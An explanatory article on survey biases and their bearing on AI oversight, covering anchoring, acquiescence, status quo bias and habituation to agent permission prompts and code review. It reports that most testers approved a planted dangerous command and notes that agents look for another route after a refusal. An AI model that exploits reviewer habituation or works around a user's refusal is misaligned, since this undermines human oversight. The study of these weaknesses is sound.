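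Burone and Leitner estimated g at 0.30 when they assumed the second offer had no effect, and at 0.42 when they allowed for one. People who value health highly tend to accept the first offer and therefore get a larger second one, so larger second offers would go with larger stated sacrifices even if the offers had no influence. A simple analysis made the second offer look more influential than the first. After Burone and Leitner corrected for this using information such as each respondent's device and time spent on each screen, the estimated effect of the second offer fell to 0.03. However, the margin of error included an effect of about 0.3, and the correction works only if reading time affects the stated sacrifice solely through the offers.

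Burone and Leitner list earlier estimates of g for environmental goods ranging from 0.36 to 0.65, the highest from Chien and colleagues. They also list one group of local residents who showed no anchoring. They suggest that people anchor less on health because they know better what it is worth to them. That is plausible, though the studies also differ in their methods.

The answers in Spain had other problems besides anchoring. After Burone and Leitner removed hasty and otherwise unusable responses, about three in ten people still named a sacrifice outside the range implied by their own two choices. The first choices also depended surprisingly little on the size of the sacrifice. Raising it from an eighth of a person's spending to half reduced acceptance only from about 59% to 45%. Yea-saying or careless clicking could explain why the drop was so small.

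### Longer series of questions

In many surveys, each person makes more than two choices. *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies* (Day, Bateman and colleagues, 2012) reports a large experiment in which respondents made a series of choices about improvements to tap water. It distinguishes position effects, which depend on how many questions a person has already answered and could come from practice or boredom, from precedent effects, which depend on what those questions offered. For example, a $40 improvement may look expensive to someone who has just seen a similar one for $10.

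Day and colleagues found robust order effects. They also showed some respondents the choices in advance, to test whether the effects came from surprise at each new offer. Advance notice changed the pattern of the effects but did not remove them. Respondents who know what is coming can still get tired and compare one offer with another.

Some respondents also seem to answer a series of questions strategically. Scheufele and Bennett (2012), in *Response Strategies and Learning in Discrete Choice Experiments*, studied repeated choices between two options and found evidence that people responded to strategic opportunities created by the order of the choices. A respondent who has already seen a good offer may reject worse ones in the hope of getting it.

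Earlier questions can affect later answers without being about money. *Distal order effects in stated preference surveys* reports an online survey about climate policy in which the order of attitude questions changed both respondents' opinions of the policies' features and the amounts they would pay.

These results can at most suggest, by analogy, a risk for AI approvals. A rater who has just read five poor answers may approve a mediocre sixth that they would have rejected after five good ones. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating involves no price, so the formula with g doesn't apply directly, but raters' standards could still drift towards the quality of the first answers they saw.

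### Permission prompts

People who work with AI agents answer far longer series of approval requests. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, but Anthropic reported in August 2026 that they reject 39% of plans, the outlines of intended work that Claude can present for approval. A general habit of agreeing therefore can't explain the 97% by itself.

Careful users could easily reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands, so the contrast doesn't show that users are careless with commands. A plan contains many decisions about what the user wants, so there is more to object to, and users may reject it just to ask for a revision. A command is usually one small step in work the user has already requested.

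Many users avoid the question. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. These standing approvals make the 97% harder to interpret. If users exempt the commands they trust, the remaining prompts should be less routine, which makes approving nearly all of them more worrying. But the people who still see many prompts may also be more cautious.

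A test with a planted item gives better evidence about attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

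With a sample of this size, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain how well the figure applies to ordinary users. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so approving a destructive command put nothing of their own at risk and was less reckless than it would have been on their own projects. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. These two effects work in opposite directions, and the study doesn't show which is stronger.

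Anthropic also gives no refusal rate for the harmless prompts in the study, so we can't tell from the 13.6% refusal rate how well testers distinguished the dangerous command from harmless ones. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, as users do with prompts in general, they were at least somewhat more suspicious of the dangerous one. But if they also refused 13.6% of harmless commands, they weren't distinguishing between them at all.

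Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares people who met it early with different people who met it late, and may not reflect habituation. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have worked faster from the start, or had tasks that produced more prompts. Long sessions also bring fatigue and a wish to finish, which can make testers less careful even if the prompts haven't become boring. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the command's position at random, or how many testers were in the late group. It published the figures in an announcement promoting a replacement for manual review, so it had an interest in showing manual review at its worst.

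Even if habituation caused the whole decline, it would explain only a small part of the problem. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early in a session, before they had much time to get used to the prompts. Some may have already formed the habit in their own work, and others may not have understood what they were approving.

Approval prompts often make it hard to tell what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents' handling of files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not told them enough to decide. A prompt usually shows the command but not its effect. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, for example, but it runs whatever code the file contains, so an attentive user could approve it as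 readily as a tired one. These reports can't show how often this happens, because nobody reports the approvals that turned out fine.

Programmers themselves describe becoming less careful. Software practitioners in the study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recalled clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study cautions against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because habit, fatigue and the need to keep working would produce the same behavior. Self-reports of attention are imperfect evidence, but these agree with the direction of Anthropic's figures.

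Users can refuse fewer actions without supervising less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. Someone who watches the work and steps in when it goes wrong may supervise an agent better than someone who clicks "approve" 200 times. Stepping in works only if the mistake can still be undone when the user notices it.

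### Repeated code review

Code review lets researchers follow the same people for longer. Programmers usually propose a change to shared code in a pull request, which a colleague can approve, comment on or send back. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over about seven months of 2025. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents in public projects, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

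Reviewers became more approving as they gained experience. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late half, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. When they pooled everyone's reviews and sorted them by experience, it rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. The smaller rise is more reliable, because people with very many reviews may dominate the last tenth of the pooled data. These rates are far below 97% partly because reviewers can comment without approving or rejecting, and most reviews in the study did neither.

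Yu and colleagues looked for explanations other than habituation. The pull requests did not get smaller, and reviewers' experience predicted approval better than the date did. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Meanwhile, the average number of inline comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most.

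Yu and colleagues consider this pattern more consistent with habituation than with justified trust. The drop in comments supports that reading less than it seems to, because good code also gives reviewers less to comment on. If the agents improved, or if users learned to give them suitable tasks, approvals would rise and comments would fall without any loss of attention. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rise in approval would be rational in that case. All the agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality.

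*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The paper describes the share that developers merged into the shared code as "essentially flat", though it also reports that this share drifted down from 91% to 85%.

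Doubling the output at a nearly constant merge rate does not show careless approval, because the extra work may have been as good as the old. If reviewers had begun to approve everything, the merge rate should have risen, if anything. At the reported rates, the number of unmerged pull requests would have grown from about two to between six and seven per developer each month, although developers may have abandoned some of those themselves.

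The reviews changed more than the merge rate. Pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout the period, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. This looks more like reviewers spreading a fixed amount of time over more work than reviewers growing bored with a familiar question. A reviewer can also approve a change without comment after reading it closely and finding nothing wrong.

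Some of the results are evidence against the idea that people approve AI code without checking it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. Developers also did not undo a larger share of changes than before. But that share doesn't reflect bugs that nobody has found yet, and the company had begun to approve some changes automatically, so not every merged change had been approved by a person.

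Evidence from public projects is also mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests by AI agents merge faster on average than human ones, perhaps because their tasks are narrower, but that those from four of the five agents receive more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that in public AI research and development projects, people reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors produced it.

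### Why bids draw noes and prompts draw yeses

The changed price in a follow-up bid suggests to the survey respondent that the price was negotiable, or that the programme is not quite what the interviewer described. A repeated permission prompt gives a programmer little new information. It looks much like the last fifty, and the programmer remembers that approving those did no visible harm. Repeated questions can therefore make survey respondents more suspicious and programmers less so.

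Refusing is also easier in a survey, where it has no consequences and often feels prudent. For someone using an agent, refusing interrupts the work. As *Let the Agent Do It?* explains, agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal. The user may then face another prompt, whereas approving would have settled the question.

Some inattention may be sensible. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds, a user would spend about 56 hours reading for each danger caught. That would be a waste of time if the damage took an afternoon to repair, but worthwhile if the command would delete a company's customer records. Users rarely know in advance how often dangerous prompts appear or how much damage they would do, and a long run of harmless prompts can lead them to underestimate both.

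Someone who deliberately saves attention should still stop at an unusual-looking command, whereas a habituated user may not notice it. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which suggests that they were habituated or didn't read it at all. But they had little to lose, so they may still have deliberately chosen not to check.

If these mechanisms are right, the direction in which answers shift should depend on what changes between questions. An agent that asks for wider access each time resembles a survey with rising bids, and its user may become more reluctant with each request. Respondents may stop reading when a survey asks dozens of nearly identical questions about trivial sums, as users may during a day of permission prompts.

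## Do people approve AI answers too readily?

Refusing a permission prompt interrupts a programmer's work, but someone who rates an AI answer usually loses nothing by disapproving. Some raters may still approve out of a general habit of agreeing. In ordinary surveys, the share of people who agree with a statement is typically about ten percentage points higher than the share who disagree with its opposite. No published study appears to have measured that gap for AI answers. But a large 2026 study shows that people's approval of political answers depends heavily on what the answers say, so habit is unlikely to explain most of that approval.

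### Testing for acquiescence

Survey researchers often test for acquiescence by giving half of a sample a statement and the other half its reverse. If people answered only according to their opinions, the share who agree with the statement would match the share who disagree with its reverse. Kalton and Schuman, in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (1982), describe an experiment by Schuman and Presser that asked about the causes of crime. In it, 59.6% agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, but only 43.2% of those given the reverse statement disagreed with it.

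If people had answered honestly, the 43.2% figure should have been at least as high as the 59.6% figure. Someone who blames individuals and social conditions equally should disagree with both statements, which adds to the first figure but not the second. The effect of acquiescence may therefore be larger than the 16-point gap.

Researchers can also ask people to choose between opposing views, so that there is no single statement to agree with. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) reports such a test from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. In 1974, 47.0% agreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. When the question also offered "women are better suited" and "both are equally suited" as answers, 33.1% chose men. In 1982 the figures were 37.7% and 24.4%. Acquiescence may not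 account for the whole difference, because the longer question also reminds people that they can consider men and women equal.

Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, gives averages from many such comparisons.

| Comparison | Number of studies | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a statement, or disagreeing with its opposite | 10 | 52% and 42% |
| Agreeing with a statement, or choosing the same view from a set of options | 8 | 14 points more agreed |
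| Agreeing with both a statement and its opposite, or disagreeing with both | 7 | 22% and 10% |

Krosnick puts the average effect at "about 10%", meaning percentage points, because the figure is the difference between two percentages.

The two wordings differ by ten points, but the error in a single question can be smaller. If 10% of people agree with anything and the rest answer honestly, the 42% who disagree with the opposite statement all belong to the honest 90%. About 47% of the honest respondents therefore hold the opinion (0.42 / 0.90). The original wording gives 52%, which is about five points too high. The error is larger for rare opinions, as it is for very high bids in valuation surveys. If only 5% of the honest respondents held the opinion, 14.5% of the sample would agree with it.

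### Larger effects in online surveys

Some online surveys have found much larger gaps. Hill and Roberts asked people in the United States and China 53 questions about political facts, rumours and conspiracy theories for a 2023 article, which they later corrected on one point (Hill and Roberts, 2025). They randomly assigned each person the original or a reversed version of each question. With one exception, a belief seemed more common when people had to agree to express it. The gap was often small, but in one case it was 42 points. When people had to agree to express the belief, 64% appeared to believe that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Hillary Clinton emails in October 2016, compared with 22% when they had to disagree. Most reversed versions only added or removed a "not", and people who overlook that word give the opposite of the answer they intend, so acquiescence may not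 be the only cause of such large gaps.

The correction concerned education. The survey company had entered −3105 for 14 people whose education was unknown, and Hill and Roberts had not noticed. Without those 14 people, respondents with postgraduate degrees acquiesced the most, which reversed the article's original finding and contradicted decades of research.

*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* attributes the odd result to inattentive and dishonest respondents, some of whom probably invented their degrees. It reports an August 2025 repeat of the experiment on the original online platform and on a panel with better respondents. On the original platform, the average gap was about 12 points and was again larger among people who claimed more education. On the better panel, it was about 5 points and had no relation to education. The paper also concludes that attention checks alone did not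 remove the pattern.

Random clicking would not create this kind of gap, because a random clicker is as likely to answer "true" to a statement as to its opposite. Careless respondents must have favoured "true". AI developers who recruit raters online could have the same problem.

### Why people agree

Agreeing is more polite than disagreeing, so people without a firm opinion may say yes out of courtesy. They may also defer to a researcher they consider more important or better informed. If deference were the main cause, people of lower social status should agree more often. According to Krosnick, some studies have found this, but just as many have not.

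Many psychologists think that some people are more agreeable than others. People who acquiesce tend to be more sociable and cooperative, though these relationships are not especially strong. Acquiescence is also fairly stable in the short term, with a correlation of about 0.75 between people's acquiescence on two occasions a month apart (1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to others). After four years the correlation falls to about 0.35, so personality is probably only part of the explanation.

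Krosnick finds more support for low effort as the explanation for acquiescence. People who read a claim usually look first for reasons to accept it, and those who are tired or uninterested may stop before they look for reasons to reject it. Others may not consider the claim at all and pick "agree" because it seems a reasonable thing to say. Acquiescence is more common when questions are difficult, when respondents are tired, and among people who have weaker cognitive skills or dislike thinking. It is also more common by telephone than face to face, even though people should feel more pressure to be polite in person. But people who care little about a topic acquiesce no more than others, which doesn't fit this explanation because they have less reason to make an effort.

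Politeness and deference should cause little acquiescence among people who rate AI answers alone at a screen. If acquiescence comes mainly from low effort, it should be worst for long or technical answers, where errors are also hardest to find. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction on AI answers.

Krosnick suggests that yes-or-no questions may suffer less from acquiescence than agree-or-disagree statements, but the evidence is limited. People who often say yes to one set of yes-or-no questions are only slightly more likely to do so on another, with an average correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for agree-or-disagree statements. This shows that people acquiesce less consistently across sets of yes-or-no questions, but the average excess of yeses could still be as large.

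### Approval of political answers

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate AI answers to political questions. They named their dataset PARETO. They wanted to find answers that people on both sides of an issue would approve. They first looked for answers on the Pareto frontier, where no other answer would win more approval from one side without losing some from the other. Of these, they considered the most neutral to be the one with the smallest difference in approval between the sides.

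The study covered 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each issue, Stray and colleagues prepared ten questions ranging from neutral to strongly partisan, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts. Five AI models each wrote a default answer to every question. One of them, GPT 5.4, also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph on each side's view. This produced 1,600 answers.

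The 7,434 participants each gave their own position on four randomly chosen issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated seven statements about each answer on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", giving 208,152 ratings in total. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response". Stray and colleagues converted the five points to scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 and averaged the scores for each side.

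| Type of answer | Score from the conservative side | Score from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Conservative (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Both sides rated an answer that argued for their own position 0.27 higher than one that argued against it, slightly more than a full step on the scale. Stray and colleagues chose the answers at random, so the difference must come mainly from what the answers said rather than from who read them. People who approved everything would have given both kinds of answer the same score.

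Participants also had to write at least 60 characters about what they liked or disliked, and Stray and colleagues used an AI model to sort the comments. Among people who rated an answer highly, 66% of those who read a balanced answer praised its balance, compared with 14% of those who read a one-sided answer. Many participants had evidently read the answers and had reasons for their ratings. Having to comment may have made them more careful than users who only click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

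People may also approve too readily because they like an answer's conclusion. Participants were at least as likely to call an answer fair when it argued only for their side as when it was balanced. The average score for "This AI response is fair" was slightly lower for balanced answers, by no more than 2%. The same people gave lower ratings to answers that argued only for the other side, so acquiescence doesn't explain the result. If a fair answer has to present both sides, many of the favorable ratings for answers that argued only for the participant's side were false approvals. But some participants may have understood "fair" to mean "reasonable".

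### What acquiescence could change

A tendency to agree that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change the difference between two answers. If it added 0.05 throughout, conservatives would still rate a balanced answer 0.06 below a conservative one. But it would affect claims about a single score. Stray and colleagues report that every issue had at least one type of answer that both sides scored above 0.60. Without the extra 0.05, any answer with a measured score below 0.65 would fall below 0.60.

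Acquiescence may not raise every score by the same amount. Suppose that 10% of participants always choose "strongly agree" and everyone else is honest. The measured score is 0.10 + 0.90 × the honest participants' average, so a measured 0.60 means an honest average of about 0.56. If the 10% always choose "agree" instead, the honest average is about 0.58. In both cases the answers stay in the same order, but the differences between their scores shrink by a tenth.

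Comparisons between groups can go wrong if one group acquiesces more. In Schuman and Scott's 1982 results, 54.5% of people with less than 12 years of schooling agreed that men are better suited to politics, compared with 24.3% of those with more than 12 years. Among people who chose between opposing views instead of agreeing or disagreeing, the gap was only 13 points, rather than 30. The change over time was similar for both versions of the question, with the share who thought men better suited falling by about nine points between 1974 and 1982. Kalton and Schuman warn that researchers can often, but not always, assume that the effect of a question's form will cancel out.

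This could make an unbalanced AI answer look balanced. If 10% of participants on the conservative side always chose "strongly agree" and nobody on the liberal side did, the honest conservatives' average for balanced answers would be about 0.64. The true difference between the sides would then be 0.05 instead of 0.01.

The other scores make such a difference less likely. If one side had a stronger habit of agreeing, it should rate all answers higher, but the two sides' scores were almost identical, both for answers that supported the rater's side and for answers that opposed it. Conservatives could still acquiesce more if they also trusted AI less, because the two effects would offset each other.

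One of the seven statements, "This AI response is biased against my view", can help check for acquiescence because agreeing with it means disapproving of the answer. Stray and colleagues reversed its scores, so disagreement counted in the answer's favour, and also used it as an attention check, but they did not use it to estimate acquiescence.

The reversed statement had the weakest correlation with the others. Stray and colleagues attribute this to the extra mental effort that reversed statements require. Acquiescence would also weaken the correlation, because someone who ticks "agree" every time both approves of the answer and calls it biased. Honest opinions could weaken it too, since an answer can be unbiased and still be vague or badly argued. The correlation was still positive, which would be unlikely if most people were ticking the same box every time.

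Stray and colleagues also took the correlations between the seven statements as evidence that they all measure a single attitude. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the answers would also correlate if some people agreed with favourable statements out of habit.

Scores on the reversed statement, that an answer is biased against the reader, are better evidence that scores can exceed 0.60. Stray and colleagues report that balanced answers averaged above 0.60 from both sides across the different statements. A habit of agreeing lowers the score on the reversed statement, so it could not have produced that result there. However, readers can judge that an answer isn't biased against them without approving of it. Since the ratings are public, researchers could also count how many people called the same answer both fair and biased against them.

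### From five points to yes or no

A score of 0.68 does not mean that 68% of people approved. If only "agree" and "strongly agree" count as a yes, the same score can come from very different approval rates, as these invented examples show.

| Ratings behind a score of 0.68 | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| 36% strongly agree, 64% neither agree nor disagree | 36% |
| 72% agree, 28% neither agree nor disagree | 72% |
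| 91% agree, 9% strongly disagree | 91% |

Reducing the scale to yes or no can change which answer ranks first. If everyone chooses "agree" for one answer, it scores 0.75 and has 100% approval. If 60% of people choose "strongly agree" for another and 40% choose "neutral", it scores 0.80 but has only 60% approval. A developer might prefer the first if they want an answer everyone approves of, or the second if they want to impress users.

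Thumbs up and thumbs down leave no option for people who would choose the middle of the scale. In the 72% example, approval would be 100% if all the neutral people said yes and 72% if they all said no. Many might not click, and if none of them did, approval would again be 100% because only the people who agreed would be counted.

Researchers can't safely assume that neutral people would split in the same proportions as everyone else. Kalton and Schuman compared surveys with and without a middle option. In one set of experiments, the middle option drew people from both sides in proportion, so the balance of opinion stayed the same, but in another set, the balance changed in two of three experiments.

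Removing the middle option could also make acquiescence worse. Krosnick points out that people who want to save effort sometimes choose the middle of a scale because it seems safe. Without that option, they may say yes instead. The PARETO scores therefore can't show how large the acquiescence effect would be with a thumbs-up button.

### Finding errors and choosing between answers

Some evaluations ask raters to look for faults instead of asking for approval. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), raters marked whether AI answers contained particular kinds of error, so they had to say no to accept an answer. A habit of saying yes would have made the answers look worse. But raters were less likely to find factual errors in assertive answers. They may have believed what the answers claimed, which reversing the question would not prevent.

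Low effort can make an answer look better or worse, depending on the form. Someone who wants to finish quickly may agree with a statement that the answer is good (acquiescence) or leave every box on an error checklist empty (default acceptance), and both make the answer look better. If the form requires a yes or no for each error, however, acquiescence makes the answer look worse, because the person tends to agree that errors are present. A difference in error rates between two studies may therefore reflect the design of their forms as well as the quality of the answers.

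Asking people which of two answers is better avoids acquiescence because neither choice is a yes. Asking how good an answer is, instead of whether people agree that it is good, can also help. According to Krosnick, people in ordinary surveys give more reliable and valid information when they rank several things than when they rate each one separately, partly because some people give everything the same rating. When researchers removed those people's responses, ratings were as valid as rankings.

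Comparisons have their own weaknesses. When people read a list of options, any effect of order tends to favour those near the top, so raters may prefer whichever AI answer they see first. Researchers can balance this out by varying the order, but they still learn only which answer is better, and both may be bad.

No published experiment appears to have compared yes-or-no, graded and side-by-side ratings of the same AI answers in a way that isolates acquiescence. A difference between the formats would not be enough to show acquiescence. Suppose 70% of people approve answer A and 70% approve answer B, but 80% prefer B when they see both. The equal approval rates could be due to habitual approval, but people could also have judged both answers good enough.

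## Do people favour the current model or the proposed change?

Side-by-side comparisons of AI answers avoid acquiescence, but status quo bias can still affect the choice if raters know that one answer comes from the model they already use. In experiments about budgets, jobs and investments, not AI, people chose an option about 17 percentage points more often when it was the current arrangement than when it was the alternative. Two public reactions to new versions of ChatGPT don't show whether users have a similar bias, because too much else differed between the versions.

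### The same options with and without a label

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, measured the bias by offering people the same options with different labels. Their 486 participants, mostly first-year MBA students, answered a questionnaire about hypothetical decisions. In one, a safety commission had to divide its budget between cars and highways. The neutral version listed the possible splits, while other versions also said that the commission already used one of them. Each participant saw only one version of each question.

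In the neutral version, 46% of students chose to give cars 60% of the budget rather than 50%. The share rose to 61% when 60% was the current split, and fell to 24% when 50% was. Each group had only about 20 students, but in 46 of 66 comparisons across the questionnaire, an option was most popular when it was the status quo, less popular in the neutral version, and least popular when something else was the status quo. Among the exceptions, students choosing between a tan car and a white one were less likely to pick a colour if the question presented it as the status quo.

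Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results with two equations, in which N is the share of people who choose an option in the neutral version:

Share choosing it when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83·N

Share choosing it when something else is the status quo = 0.83·N

The first equation has the same form as the model of yea-saying in valuation surveys. The students answered as if 17% of them would keep whatever they had and the other 83% would ignore the labels. If AI reviewers behaved the same way, a new model version that 60% of them preferred without labels would get about 50% of the vote against the current version (0.83 × 0.60). This calculation is only an illustration, and the 17% might not apply to people who know both models well. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a weaker bias among people with stronger preferences.

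Whenever a problem had a status quo option, that option also came first on the list, so its position may explain some of its advantage. Xiao, Lam and colleagues nevertheless replicated the basic finding in *Revisiting status quo bias* (2021), a preregistered study of about 600 Americans. They tested four of the original problems and found strong support for the bias in three.

One of the original questions measured the bias in rent. Some students were asked how much extra rent a firm should pay to move from an old office to a newer, better-located one, and others how large a rent reduction it should demand to move the other way. The average answers were about 10% and 22% on a comparable scale. The new landlord would pay the moving costs, so without a bias the two figures should have been nearly equal.

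### Choices that include staying put

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a survey by Hartman, Doane and Woo that offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability, including their current one. Among customers who already had reliable power, 60.2% chose to keep their current service, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other customers had. Among customers with unreliable power, 58.3% chose to keep their current service and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

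Some of these customers may have had good reasons to prefer their current service. They weren't randomly assigned to reliable or unreliable power, and people who often lose power may have bought a generator or given up equipment that needs a steady supply. Their preferences could therefore have adapted to the service they had, whereas Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students had no time to adapt.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied a decision with real consequences, the choice of health insurance by Harvard University employees. Employees could change plans every year, but only about 3% did. The comparison group was newly hired employees, who had no existing plan to keep. Among people aged 52 to 61, 24.7% of the newest employees chose the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 50.0% of those who had enrolled before 1980. The gap was similar or proportionally larger at younger ages.

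Long-standing employees may also have stayed with their plan because it let them keep their doctors. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan with the same freedom to choose a doctor, 466 existing subscribers moved to it, while few moved to the new plans from other insurers. These subscribers were evidently willing to switch when they could still choose their doctor. They may also have found the cheaper plan easier to evaluate because they already understood Blue Cross.

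People may stick with an earlier choice because it is still the best one, so doing so isn't evidence of bias by itself. In another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments, students decided how many aircraft an airline should lease in each of two years. When the first year's economic forecast was bad, 62% chose a large fleet. When the same bad forecast came in the second year, after a good one, 79% chose or kept a large fleet. The earlier decision probably explains the difference. But this was the clearest result from four versions of the experiment, and only two versions produced statistically significant effects.

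### The pull of a default

A default takes effect unless the person changes it, whether or not it is the current arrangement. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out design, where an option applies unless people decline it, with an opt-in design, where they have to request it. For choices with two possible answers, the opt-out design raised take-up by an average of 27 percentage points. Across all the results, the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

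The effect of defaults varied widely. It was significant and in the expected direction in 46 cases, not significant in ten, and in the opposite direction in two. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the effect of a particular approval button could be far from 27 points. Jachimowicz and colleagues also checked whether researchers had failed to publish weak results. If anything, the missing results seemed to be ones with large effects, though such checks are less reliable when results vary this much.

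Defaults had a stronger effect when people took them as a recommendation or felt that the preselected option already belonged to them. When a company replaces an AI model and an app preselects the new version, users may read that as the developer's advice but still regard the old version as theirs. In that case, default acceptance favours the change and status quo bias opposes it.

The 27-point difference is between two defaults, so it doesn't show how much a preselected yes raises approval compared with a neutral question. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an organ donation experiment in which 82% agreed to donate when donation was the default, 79% when they had to choose actively, and 42% when not donating was the default. Compared with an active choice, preselecting yes raised agreement by three points and preselecting no lowered it by 37. When most people would approve anyway,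 a preselected yes can't raise the total much, but it may still lead people to approve the few items they should reject.

In the new experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, default options had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial or absent one when they had more time. A reviewer who compares two model versions over a week may therefore be less inclined to favour the default than someone who has to dismiss an "update now" message to get back to work.

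### Sound reasons to stay

Keeping an inferior model can be a good decision for reasons beyond the time and money that switching can take. Samuelson and Zeckhauser explain that a product that has proved reliable can be a safer choice than an untried one. It can also be sensible to analyse a decision carefully once and keep to it until circumstances change, because each new analysis takes time.

Suppose a team believes that a new model has a 70% chance of saving it 10 hours of work a month and a 30% chance of adding 15 hours. The expected saving is 2.5 hours a month (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15). If the team expects to replace the new model after six months, the model would save only 15 hours on average over that time. Rewriting the team's software for it would take 30 hours, so the team should keep its current model, even though the new one is probably better.

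The answer changes if the team can return to the old model after one bad month without extra work. It then has a 70% chance of saving 60 hours over the six months and a 30% chance of losing 15, for an expected saving of 37.5 hours. That is more than the 30 hours of rewriting, so the team should try the new model. A refusal to switch is therefore better evidence of bias when people can easily reverse the decision.

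Samuelson and Zeckhauser ruled out most of these reasons in their questions. In the investment question, for example, they said that taxes and fees on any change would be insignificant. They concede that some students may still have assumed an existing budget had been set for a good reason. In the job question, an assistant professor would also have put time and effort into the current college.

Loss aversion can explain some of the remaining status-quo bias. If a new model writes better code but holds duller conversations, a user who counts losses more heavily than gains may reject it, and would also have rejected the old model if she had started with the new one. People also tend to regret a bad result more when it comes from making a change than from doing nothing. Managers who chose the current option may defend it to protect their reputations. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the bias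 even in questions that did not describe anything as a gain or a loss, so loss aversion is unlikely to be the only cause.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord suspected that many people opposed enhancing human intelligence out of status quo bias, and developed the reversal test to check. The same reasoning can apply to a setting of an AI model, such as the length of its answers.

Suppose a team rejects making a chatbot's answers slightly longer because it thinks users would be worse off. The team should then consider making them slightly shorter. If it thinks that would also be worse, it is claiming that the current length is better than any length close to it. Few lengths can have that property, so it would be a coincidence if the current one did. The team therefore has to explain why it does, and if it can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

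A team can answer the suspicion of status-quo bias by giving a good reason for keeping the current setting. Bostrom and Ord accept, for instance, that the human heart is probably about the right size for the body, because evolution would have selected against worse sizes. A developer who has tested several answer lengths and kept the best one can make a similar argument. The expense or disruption of a change can also justify keeping the current setting. So can risk, but only if the expected losses outweigh the expected gains.

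Bostrom and Ord added a second test to deal with arguments about the drawbacks of making a change. In their thought experiment, a chemical in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and doctors can offset the damage with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they originally were unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would want to add more of the chemical to keep intelligence at its current level. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, it would also have been good to raise it by the same amount if the chemical had never been there.

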